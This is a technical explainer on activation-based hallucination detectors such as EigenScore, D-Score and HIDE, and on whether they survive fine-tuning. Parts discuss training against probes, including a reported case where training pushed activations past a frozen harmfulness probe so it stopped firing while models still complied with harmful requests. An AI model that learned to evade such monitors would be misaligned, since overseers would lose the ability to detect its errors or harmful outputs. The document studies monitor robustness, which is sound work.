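# Do uncertainty signals in a language model's activations survive training against them?

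## What are these signals, and what would it mean for one to survive training?

Large language models sometimes produce fluent answers that are false or unsupported by any source, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to catch them is to compute an uncertainty signal for each answer, a number that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. The signal can come from the wording of the answer, the probabilities the model gives to its words, or the model's internal activations. Signals from activations are geometric when they depend on how the activations are arranged, such as how far apart they lie or how many directions they vary in.

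These scores began as diagnostics for finished models. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, tested its score on published models without fine-tuning them. But developers rarely leave a model unchanged, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift toward using uncertainty estimates to guide a model's behavior as well as evaluate it, sometimes as the reward in reinforcement learning. A signal may therefore have to work on a model that has changed since the signal was last checked, or even on one whose training rewarded a low score.

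### Hidden states and spread

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after every layer the model holds a vector for it, a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. The draw is random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time.

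That randomness makes it possible to test a model's uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly. A model asked ten times for the capital of France will give the same answer each time, but it may name six towns when asked ten times for the birthplace of a minor poet. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that treat such disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues compare the answers' activations instead of their wording. Their method samples ten answers, takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at a middle layer, and measures how widely the ten vectors spread. A wider spread gives a higher score, called EigenScore. The hope is that hidden states track meaning more than wording, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" produce similar vectors.

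Other scores need only one text. *D-Score* (2026) passes the text through the model once and computes a score from the spectrum of all the tokens' hidden states, meaning how their variation is divided among directions. *EigenTrack* (2025) follows spectral features as the text grows and reports flatter, more noise-like spectra for hallucinated passages. Disorder within one text differs from disagreement among ten, and training may not affect both alike.

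A probe, another kind of readout, is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict a property such as correctness. Unlike EigenScore, which applies a fixed formula, a probe learns from examples which direction in the activations to use. Much of the evidence about training concerns probes and may not fully apply to formulas.

Spread misses some wrong answers even in a model that hasn't been trained against it. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the vectors cluster and the score is low. Chen and colleagues discuss these self-consistent hallucinations and try to detect some of them by clipping extreme activations before computing the score.

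Studies also use different definitions of an error. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeds 0.5. They also use a second rule based on the similarity of sentence embeddings. *D-Score* looks for texts with at least one false or unsupported claim. Other studies use another language model as the judge. A correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference is an error under the overlap rule, though a judge would probably accept it. Detection figures are therefore hard to compare across studies, and it is more informative to compare figures from before and after training under the same labelling rule.

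### Post-training methods

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with good responses and raises the probability of those responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and shifts probability towards the preferred one in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that DPO takes gradient steps directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem. Each answer is checked by a program or against an answer key, and training makes the correct ones more probable.

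Any of these methods can be used with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added alongside them, which saves memory.

A KL penalty penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual argument that, without this penalty, reward maximisation can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Makes Might* that the penalty acts on the output distribution. This matters for geometric signals because the penalty does not directly discourage rearranging hidden states as long as the output probabilities stay close to the reference model's.

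### Three kinds of pressure

Incidental pressure is training for some other goal that happens to alter the signal. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on question-answering data, using LoRA and other methods. They then checked whether uncertainty scores, which the training did not use, separated right answers from wrong ones better or worse than before. Most post-training puts this kind of pressure on uncertainty signals.

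Under reward pressure, the signal affects the reward in reinforcement learning, but no gradient passes through it. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, Latent-GRPO, which bases the reward on the geometry of hidden states. It builds on the observation that the final hidden states of correct solutions cluster together. Among 1,000 sampled solutions to school mathematics problems, correct ones lay on average 0.25 from the centre and incorrect ones 1.03. For each problem, the method samples a group of answers, estimates a centre while giving outliers less weight, and rewards each answer for lying close to it. The reward includes no external check of correctness. The training algorithm receives only a number for each answer and makes high-scoring answers more probable, without computing how a small change to a hidden state would have changed the score.

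A reward based on activations can come from the model in training or from a frozen copy. Latent-GRPO uses the activations of the model in training, so a change in their geometry can change the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also bases rewards on activations, using probes that grade how well the model retracts or corrects doubtful claims. But it runs the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the model in training has written. The trained model can then raise its reward only by writing something different, because changes to its own hidden states don't affect the frozen copy.

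Gradient pressure goes further by making the signal a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Differentiating that term gives the direction in which to move each activation. Wang and colleagues add such a term to RLVR. They take the hidden states of the correct answers to a problem, at the token just before the final answer begins, and compute the average cosine similarity between pairs (1 means the vectors point the same way). The total loss is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus 0.001 × (1 − average similarity), so each update pulls the correct answers' vectors together, from a starting similarity of about 0.84. They aimed to improve mathematical performance, not to detect errors, but a spread score also measures how close sampled answers are to each other.

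We would expect the risk to a signal to grow from incidental to reward to gradient pressure, because the training has more and more information about how to change the score. But we can infer little from this order about how far the activations will move, and even incidental training can move them a long way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared base models with successors fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning and found cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between their activations on the same prompts. For the reinforcement learning checkpoints in a preliminary run, the cosines were 0.9998 or higher, so surviving a run like that is not much of a test for a signal.

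### Four meanings of "survive"

Suppose a score averages 0 on right answers and 1.5 on wrong ones, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. An operator sets an alarm to go off above 0.75, halfway between the two averages. The alarm catches 77% of the wrong answers, which is its recall, and also goes off on 23% of the right ones.

These figures depend on the threshold. AUROC, the usual summary of a detector, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For two bell curves of equal width there is a short formula, which Tsatsos derives. Write d′ for the gap between the means in standard deviations. The difference between one wrong and one right score is itself bell-shaped, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the chance that it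 is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 1.5 that gives Φ(1.06), or about 0.86. This is a fairly generous example. When Kang and colleagues ran EigenScore on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.71 on trivia questions and 0.69 on school mathematics.

If training lowers every score by 1, the gap between the means for right and wrong answers is still 1.5, so AUROC stays at 0.86. But the alarm, still set at 0.75, now goes off on 40% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones.

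| Situation | AUROC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, alarm at 0.75 | 0.86 | 77% | 23% |
| Every score falls by 1, alarm still at 0.75 | 0.86 | 40% | 4% |
| Every score falls by 1, alarm moved to −0.25 | 0.86 | 77% | 23% |
| Only wrong answers' scores fall by 1, alarm at 0.75 | 0.64 | 40% | 23% |

The ranking survives training, but the alarm then misses most wrong answers. In an example with 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the alarm goes off about 336 times before training and is right 46% of the time. After training, it goes off about 112 times and is right 71% of the time. The failure is hard to notice in use, because an operator who looks only at the alarms sees fewer and more accurate ones, while the number of missed wrong answers rises from about 45 to about 120.

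In the strictest sense, a signal survives if a threshold fixed before training still works, with recall and false alarms close to their old values. A deployed monitor needs this if nobody will recalibrate it. AUROC alone can't show whether the threshold still works. Tsatsos measured both AUROC and the rate of false alarms, for probes that detect harmful requests rather than errors. On an independent set of prompts, carrying a probe over unchanged from a base model to its successor moved AUROC by at most 0.042. But the scores drifted up rather than down, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the probes flagged at their default threshold rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

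A weaker claim is that wrong answers still tend to score above right ones, even if the scores themselves have shifted. AUROC measures this when someone applies the old score unchanged to the new model. If the ranking is still good, people can use it to check the answers most likely to be wrong first, and a new threshold can turn it back into an alarm. In the last row of the table, the scores of wrong answers have moved towards those of right ones and AUROC has dropped to 0.64, which no new threshold can repair. Recall at the old threshold is 40% there, the same as in the harmless-looking shift, so an operator cannot tell from a fall in recall alone which of the two has happened.

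An even weaker claim is that a refit readout works. To test this, someone collects answers from the trained model, labels them, and fits a new probe or threshold to its activations. If that succeeds, the information is still there in some form, even if the old readout misses it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a real case like the shifted example, under gradient pressure and again for harmfulness. Training against a frozen probe pushed the activations of harmful and harmless responses together across the probe's boundary, so the probe stopped firing even though the models still complied with many harmful requests. A new probe separated the two classes about as well as before training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also reports that retrained probes recovered high accuracy.

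Refitting requires new labels from the new model. A fixed formula has no weights to relearn, so refitting it only means choosing another threshold, layer or token position. Position can matter a good deal. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from base models carried over to the post-trained versions with little loss at the tokens of the text under judgment, but only partly at the position where the answer forms. A claim that a signal survived should therefore include the position where it was read.

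The remaining meaning concerns the model rather than the detector, specifically whether the model's errors fall along with the score. When a method trains a model towards lower uncertainty, a lower average score afterwards shows only that the training achieved its objective. In the shifted example, the average fell by one point and the model still got 200 answers in 1,000 wrong. Only an independent check of the answers can show whether they improved. Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction for ordinary fine-tuning, between errors becoming rarer and errors becoming easier to detect.

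The model can also improve while the detector gets worse. Suppose that 150 of those 200 wrong answers are scattered guesses, with a mean score of 2, and 50 are self-consistent errors that score like right answers, with a mean of 0. AUROC is then about 0.82. If training removes 120 of the scattered errors and changes nothing else, 80 wrong answers remain and AUROC falls to about 0.66, because most of the remaining errors are self-consistent ones that spread could never detect.

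## How are spectral and geometric uncertainty scores computed?

Each of these scores takes a matrix, a table of numbers recorded while the model runs, and reduces it to one number or a short list. The scores detect different things mainly because they use different matrices. EigenScore has one column for each sampled answer, so it measures disagreement between answers. The D-Score has one column for each token of a single text, so it measures how varied the hidden states are within that text. Attention-based scores use a table of how much each token draws on the tokens before it, which contains no hidden states. If a model gave ten identical answers, each long and varied, its EigenScore would be low but its D-Score could still be high.

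Most of the scores are called spectral because they use a matrix's eigenvalues or singular values. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) explains that if a few eigenvalues are large, most of the variation lies in a few directions, and if the eigenvalues are similar in size, it is spread over many. Singular values serve the same purpose for a rectangular matrix Z. Their squares are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, the matrix of dot products between Z's columns.

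### Sampled answers by dimensions

To compute EigenScore, Chen and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, and allow only the five most likely tokens at each step. They take the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token, a vector of d numbers, and use these vectors as the columns of a d × K matrix Z, where K = 10. They chose this layer and token based on a test on LLaMA-7B, where layers near the middle worked much better than early or final ones and the last token worked better than an average over all tokens.

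The next step is centring. An ordinary covariance matrix subtracts the average answer from every answer, which leaves only the differences between them. The published EigenScore formula instead subtracts from each vector the mean of its own d coordinates, so whatever the answers have in common stays in. The result is a K × K matrix

Σ = Zᵀ J Z, with J = I − (1/d)11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The entry for answers i and j is the dot product of their centred vectors, which is large when the two point the same way.

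The determinant of Σ is the squared volume of the box that the ten vectors span. Vectors that point in different directions span a large volume, and similar ones span a thin sliver. If two answers coincide, the volume is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. To prevent that, Chen and colleagues add α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.001. Then they take the logarithm of the determinant and divide by the number of answers:

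EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, summarise a similar matrix differently. They also sample ten answers, but at temperature 1.0, and they neither centre nor regularise. They divide each singular value σᵢ by the sum of all of them, which gives proportions pᵢ, and compute

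effective rank = exp(H), with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and equals the number of vectors if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. Dividing by the sum cancels the scale, so doubling every vector leaves the effective rank unchanged but raises the EigenScore. The method can also use several layers per answer, with a column for each, but the main experiments use only the middle layer.

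For example, suppose three answers have vectors of length 1, ignoring centring and using natural logarithms with α = 0.001. If the answers are identical, every entry of Σ is 1 and the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. The EigenScore is then (ln 3.001 + 2 ln 0.001)/3, or about −4.24. Only one singular value, √3, is nonzero, so the effective rank is 1. If the vectors are mutually orthogonal, all three eigenvalues are 1, the EigenScore is ln 1.001, or about 0, and the effective rank is 3.

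| Three answers | Eigenvalues of Σ | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 3, 0, 0 | −4.24 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal to them | 2, 1, 0 | −2.07 | 1.97 |
| All different, every pair with cosine 0.9 | 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −1.19 | 2.18 |
| Mutually orthogonal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

In the two middle rows, both scores rate three answers with pairwise cosines of 0.9 as more uncertain than two identical answers and one orthogonal to them. This is surprising because the first set could be rewordings of a single answer, while the second could come from a model that contradicts itself one time in three. EigenScore ranks them this way because it uses the logarithms of eigenvalues. An exact repeat leaves an eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.9, while a slight rewording raises it to about 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.3.

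Sampled answers sometimes repeat word for word, and these copies have the same hidden states because a model's computation is deterministic up to the moment it draws a token. Each repeat adds an eigenvalue at the floor and so contributes −0.69 to a ten-answer score. EigenScore therefore depends partly on how many answers are exact copies, which probably matters most for questions with one- or two-word answers. In the example, three rewordings of one answer would have an effective rank of 2.18, so we shouldn't take literally Wang and colleagues' description of effective rank as the "effective number of semantic categories".

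Chen and colleagues justify the log determinant using information theory. If a vector follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, its differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, equals ½ log det C plus a constant. A larger log determinant then means more entropy, so the score would measure the entropy of the answers' meanings if the hidden states captured meaning and followed a Gaussian. However, the matrix in the formula isn't C, because it keeps what the answers have in common. With ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, the sample version of C has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so its determinant is zero and the entropy formula gives minus infinity. The entropy argument reasonably motivates the score, but it doesn't show that EigenScore measures entropy.

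The scores also depend on implementation details. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes an EigenScore that averages the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, reads the last layer by default and uses base-10 logarithms. Changing the base alone would turn −4.24 into −1.84, which doesn't affect ranking but invalidates thresholds copied from code that uses a different base. Using the last layer and averaging over tokens matter more, since Chen and colleagues found that both made detection worse.

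Chen and colleagues ran the original tests in 2024 on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which are now old models. They used four question-answering datasets, two with a passage to read (CoQA and SQuAD) and two without (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). The AUROC figures below are for LLaMA-7B, and an answer counts as correct if the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and that of the reference answer is above 0.9. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between the sampled answers. Perplexity here is the average negative log probability of the tokens in one answer, so it needs no extra samples.

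| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

EigenScore had a clear lead where answers were longer, but none on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. For these figures, Chen and colleagues clipped extreme activations, meaning the lowest and highest 0.2% of each neuron's recent values. Clipping helped only a little; without it, the CoQA figure was 0.79. Detection improved with more samples, up to about 15, and got much worse at temperatures above 1.

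Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with EigenScore on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They labelled answers by ROUGE-L overlap, using a cut-off of 0.5. Effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777 on the three models, compared with 0.762, 0.752 and 0.771 for EigenScore. The two differed by at most 0.009 in each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for detection, although scale affects them differently.

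The same experiment included semantic entropy, which uses a separate language model to group the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It doesn't use hidden states. Its averages were 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774, within 0.006 of effective rank's averages on every model. The hidden states therefore seem to have held about as much information about errors as the wording of the answers did. The geometric score's main advantage is that it doesn't need the second model.

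Three claims link spread to error. The first is that an uncertain model's answers disagree. This follows from how sampling works, although a question with many good answers, such as "Name a French painter", also produces disagreement. The second is that hidden states track meaning. This is an assumption, supported indirectly by the fact that the scores detect errors better than chance. The third is that disagreement goes along with being wrong. This is an empirical regularity, and the exceptions are self-consistent hallucinations, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model whose knowledge is systematically wrong or outdated.

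### Tokens by dimensions

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one. Other scores avoid this because they are computed from the hidden states of all the tokens in a single text, which form a d × T matrix H, where T is the number of tokens. The columns of H represent tokens rather than alternative answers, so these scores need a justification other than the argument that an uncertain model gives inconsistent answers.

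The *D-Score* counts how many singular values of H are close to the largest one. For a threshold τ greater than 1,

D = the number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ.

If the singular values are 100, 40, 12 and 5 and τ is 10, the D-Score is 3. The count can jump when τ changes. For example, if the three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.9 represent tokens, their singular values are 1.67, 0.32 and 0.32. The largest is 5.3 times the others, so the D-Score is 1 when τ is 5 and 3 when τ is 6. Real texts have many more tokens and a smoother spectrum. On Llama-3-8B, a broad range of layers and thresholds gave similar results.

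The rationale for the D-Score is that when a model reads a false claim that contradicts what it has learned, its hidden states may represent both the claim and some evidence against it. Suppose H = S + C, where S represents the text's content and C represents the conflict. If the directions of C are orthogonal to those of S, the singular values of H are those of S and C combined. Suppose also that no singular value of C exceeds σ₁(S), the largest singular value of S, and that q of C's singular values are at least σ₁(S)/τ. Adding C to S then raises the D-Score by at least q.

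This is easy to prove, but it is not known whether real hallucinations add a component like C. *D-Score* calls the orthogonality assumption idealized and presents the link to hallucination as a hypothesis. That hypothesis can't hold for errors that the model has no information about. Long or complicated texts could also use more directions without containing anything false.

The experiments ran texts that human annotators had already checked through Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B in a single pass. On FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written texts with factual errors marked, the AUROC was 0.63, 0.67 and 0.64 respectively. On the summaries in RAGTruth, where an error is a statement that the source document doesn't support, it was 0.57, 0.62 and 0.60. These modest figures are probably somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best-performing layer. The closest earlier hidden-state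 score reached 0.57 to 0.58 on FAVA-Annotation.

To test the conflict hypothesis further, the researchers asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to flag. If the D-Score detects conflicts inside the model, it should do better on the remaining texts. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.64 to 0.65 on Vicuna-7B, and stayed at 0.63 on Llama-2-7B. Only the Llama-3-8B result gives the hypothesis real support, and that subset had just 118 texts.

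*EigenTrack* tracks a similar matrix over time. At each token, it joins the hidden states from several layers into one vector and stacks the vectors of the last N tokens into a matrix. Each singular value σᵢ of this matrix gives a covariance eigenvalue λᵢ = σᵢ²/N. From the eigenvalues it computes 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratio λ₁/λ₂, and the entropy of the eigenvalues normalized to sum to 1. A small recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, processes these features as the text grows and outputs a classification. Values of N from 25 to 50 gave a good balance of accuracy and speed.

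Some of the features compare the eigenvalues with those of pure noise. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the non-zero covariance eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random numbers with variance s² fall between s²(1 − √q)² and s²(1 + √q)², where q is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With s² = 1 and q = 0.25, this range runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Eigenvalues well above the range suggest real structure. *EigenTrack* proposes that this structure weakens during a hallucination, so the spectrum moves towards the noise pattern. The hidden states of neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so this baseline is rough, but the classifier can still use the distance from it if that distance differs between good and bad answers.

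The classifier needs labels, and *EigenTrack*'s method of getting them is a concern. It gives the model a passage and asks either the matching question or an unrelated one. Answers to the matching question are labelled factual and answers to the unrelated one hallucinated, with a language model checking the answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but a classifier could do well on this task by recognising that a question doesn't fit its passage. Detection improved sharply within the first few tokens of the answer and then levelled off, as we would expect if the mismatch were the main clue. *EigenTrack* instead interprets this pattern as uncertainty building up early.

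Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, look at the relation between two sets of hidden states instead of the spread of one. Their idea is that a well-grounded answer depends on the prompt, while a hallucinated one has come loose from it. Their method, HIDE, picks up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number, n, from the answer, and takes their hidden states at the middle layer. For each set it builds an n × n table of similarities, where two hidden states x and x′ have similarity exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), with zeros on the diagonal. If K is the table for the prompt and L the one for the answer, the score is

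(1/n²) [tr(KL) + sum(K) sum(L)/n² − (2/n) sum(KL)],

where tr adds the diagonal entries and sum adds all of them. A low score suggests a hallucination.

HIDE's formula is a modified version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which with this kind of similarity is zero exactly when two variables are independent. But HSIC needs paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE picks keywords from the prompt and the answer separately, so only their order pairs the third keyword of the prompt with the third keyword of the answer. HSIC's link to independence is therefore little help in interpreting HIDE's score.

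A very small γ is also a problem because it makes all the similarities close to 1. The score for n keywords is then about (n − 1)/n², whatever the hidden states contain, which gives 0.25 for two keywords and 0.05 for twenty. Chatterjee and colleagues report that detection was stable for γ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³, and that a standard HSIC estimator gave values no larger than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in their comparison. This suggests that their similarities were nearly constant and that much of the score's variation came from answer length.

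HIDE needs only one generation, and it needs labels only to set a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on four question-answering datasets with six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3-8B its average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.67 for EigenScore with five samples, half the number in EigenScore's original design. Across all settings, HIDE took about half as long as the methods that sample five answers. It did worse on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 on Llama-3-8B against EigenScore's 0.81. A single-token answer always scores zero, so HIDE marks "Greece" as a hallucination even when it is correct.

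### Attention between tokens

Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head has an attention matrix A with one row and one column per token. The entry in row u and column i is the share of token u's attention that goes to token i, so each row adds up to 1. A token can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of A are therefore its diagonal entries, each of which is the share of a token's attention that goes to the token itself.

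AttentionScore, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the average logarithm of these diagonal entries over all T tokens and all heads of a layer. AttentionScore and EigenScore both average the logarithms of eigenvalues, but EigenScore depends on the angles between answers, while AttentionScore depends on how much tokens attend to themselves. Computing AttentionScore takes one pass and no labels.

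Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the attention matrix as a network, with tokens as points and attention as weighted links. From it they form a Laplacian, a matrix that graph theorists use to study bottlenecks. This matrix also has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues need no heavy computation. The eigenvalue for token i is

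ℓᵢ = dᵢ − Aᵢᵢ,

where dᵢ is the average attention that token i gets from itself and all later tokens. If a token gets an average of 0.30 and pays itself 0.05, its eigenvalue is 0.25. Their method, LapEigvals, collects the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on labelled answers.

Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information. A later paper from the same group, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), gives a simpler account. The quantity dᵢ was already known as the sink score, which researchers use to find attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. The first token in a text is often one.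 LapEigvals therefore measures how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens, minus self-attention. The 2026 paper trains a probe directly on the largest sink scores and reports better detection than the earlier attention-based methods in most settings. This doesn't show that sinks cause hallucinations, which the paper leaves to future experiments.

Sinks also distort the ordinary spectrum of attention. If every one of n tokens attends only to the first, the matrix AᵀA has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to n. This looks like a strong flow of information, but every token gets the same thing. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, correct for this by weighting each token by the average attention it gets. Write M for the diagonal matrix of these averages over all n tokens. They then use the eigenvalues λₖ of

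(1/n) M⁻¹ Aᵀ A,

and summarise them by the participation ratio

s = (1/n) (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ².

Like effective rank, this is a soft count of directions, but divided by the number of tokens, n. It is 1 if all n eigenvalues are equal and 1/n if only one is non-zero.

Their uncertainty score, SAUQ, combines this ratio with the probabilities of the generated tokens. It takes one head from each layer in the middle third of the model, the one with the highest participation ratio by a cheaper formula, and updates a confidence value at each token:

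cₜ = 0.2 pₜ + 0.8 sₜ cₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the probability of the token and sₜ the participation ratio at that step. If the previous confidence was 0.9 and the new token has probability 0.9, a ratio of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.54, and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.25. SAUQ averages the logarithms of these values over the answer, turns the average into an uncertainty for each layer and keeps the highest. It takes one generation and no labels.

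Here, fewer active directions mean more uncertainty, whereas for the D-Score and effective rank, more directions do. The two are compatible because the matrices hold different things. Whether more spread means more or less uncertainty is therefore a separate hypothesis for each matrix, which only experiments can settle.

Viganò and colleagues evaluated SAUQ on Llama-3.1-8B with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. A ratio of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. SAUQ averaged 0.51 on two summarisation datasets, the best of the methods compared, and 0.38 on four question-answering datasets, where the best method reached 0.42. EigenScore averaged −0.07 on summarisation and 0.29 on question answering.

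Comparing SAUQ with an earlier method, RAUQ, shows what the spectral part adds, because RAUQ has the same update rule but uses the attention paid to the previous token instead of sₜ. RAUQ scored 0.41 on summarisation and 0.37 on question answering. So the spectrum helped with long inputs but made little difference for short questions, where SAUQ's performance must come largely from the token probabilities and the update rule.

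### Fixed formulas and trained probes

EigenScore, effective rank, the D-Score, HIDE, AttentionScore and SAUQ are unsupervised methods that use fixed formulas with no learned weights. Setting an alarm threshold for them still takes labelled answers, and choosing the layer often does too. EigenTrack and LapEigvals are probes that take spectral features as input and learn from labels which features matter and whether each one goes up or down with errors.

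In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues tested AttentionScore, which sums log determinants across attention heads, on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model judging correctness. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. When they kept the log determinants separate for each head and trained a logistic regression on them, the AUROC rose to 0.84, and with Laplacian eigenvalues it was 0.89. Summing loses information because it gives every head the same weight and sign, so heads that respond to errors in opposite ways cancel out.

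The gap is sometimes smaller. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with a published method that trains 1,024 small classifiers on labelled activations. The trained method classified 83% of answers correctly, and EigenScore classified 81% correctly when the prompt included 50 example questions. Probes trained on labels can also work less well on new datasets. When Binkowski and colleagues trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another, detection got worse for LapEigvals and the other attention-based probes.

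When a model is trained further, the parts of a detector that can go out of date are the ones fitted to the old model. Every method in the table also needs a threshold to work as an alarm.

| Score | What it runs on | Likely error when the score is | Fitted or chosen for a model, besides the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 10 generations | high | layer and token |
| Effective rank | 10 generations | high | layer and token |
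| D-Score | 1 pass over a text | high | layer and τ |
| EigenTrack | 1 generation | high (learned) | layers, window and all classifier weights |
| HIDE | 1 generation | low | layer, γ and number of keywords |
| LapEigvals | 1 generation | high (learned) | compression and regression weights |
| SAUQ | 1 generation | high | range of layers and the weight 0.2 |

The fixed formulas have an advantage over probes that read hidden states directly. Such a probe measures activations along a particular direction, so it can fail if training rotates them. The formulas use singular values, which a rotation doesn't change because they depend only on the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them. *D-Score* proves that its own count is unchanged by rotation, and the same holds for effective rank. It also holds for EigenScore, apart from a usually small effect of its unusual centring.

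## What do the scores respond to besides uncertainty?

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the values of the spectral formulas, but training also changes what the model writes. If a score partly tracks a feature of the text, such as its length, training can lower the score by changing that feature while the model makes as many errors as before. Interpreting a drop in the score therefore requires knowing what it measured before training.

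### Answer length

EigenScore correlates strongly with answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated it and other detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. EigenScore's Pearson correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so a straight-line fit on length would account for 68% and 80% of the variation in the score. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly with length, at 0.44 and 0.63.

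One likely reason EigenScore is higher for longer answers is that they rarely repeat word for word. If two samples agree on each token with probability 0.9, two-token answers match exactly 81% of the time and twenty-token answers 12%. Each exact copy lowers the EigenScore sharply. A model can therefore get a low score on short answers and a high one on long answers even when its uncertainty about each token is the same.

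Effective rank also correlated with length, at 0.76 and 0.80. Unlike Wang and colleagues' score, this version uses eigenvalues instead of singular values and seems to be computed from the tokens of one answer rather than from ten sampled answers. The effective rank of T vectors can't exceed T, so a longer answer can have a higher value regardless of its content. *The Illusion of Progress* proposed that a low rank would indicate hallucinations, but wrong answers tended to be longer in its data, which would raise their rank.

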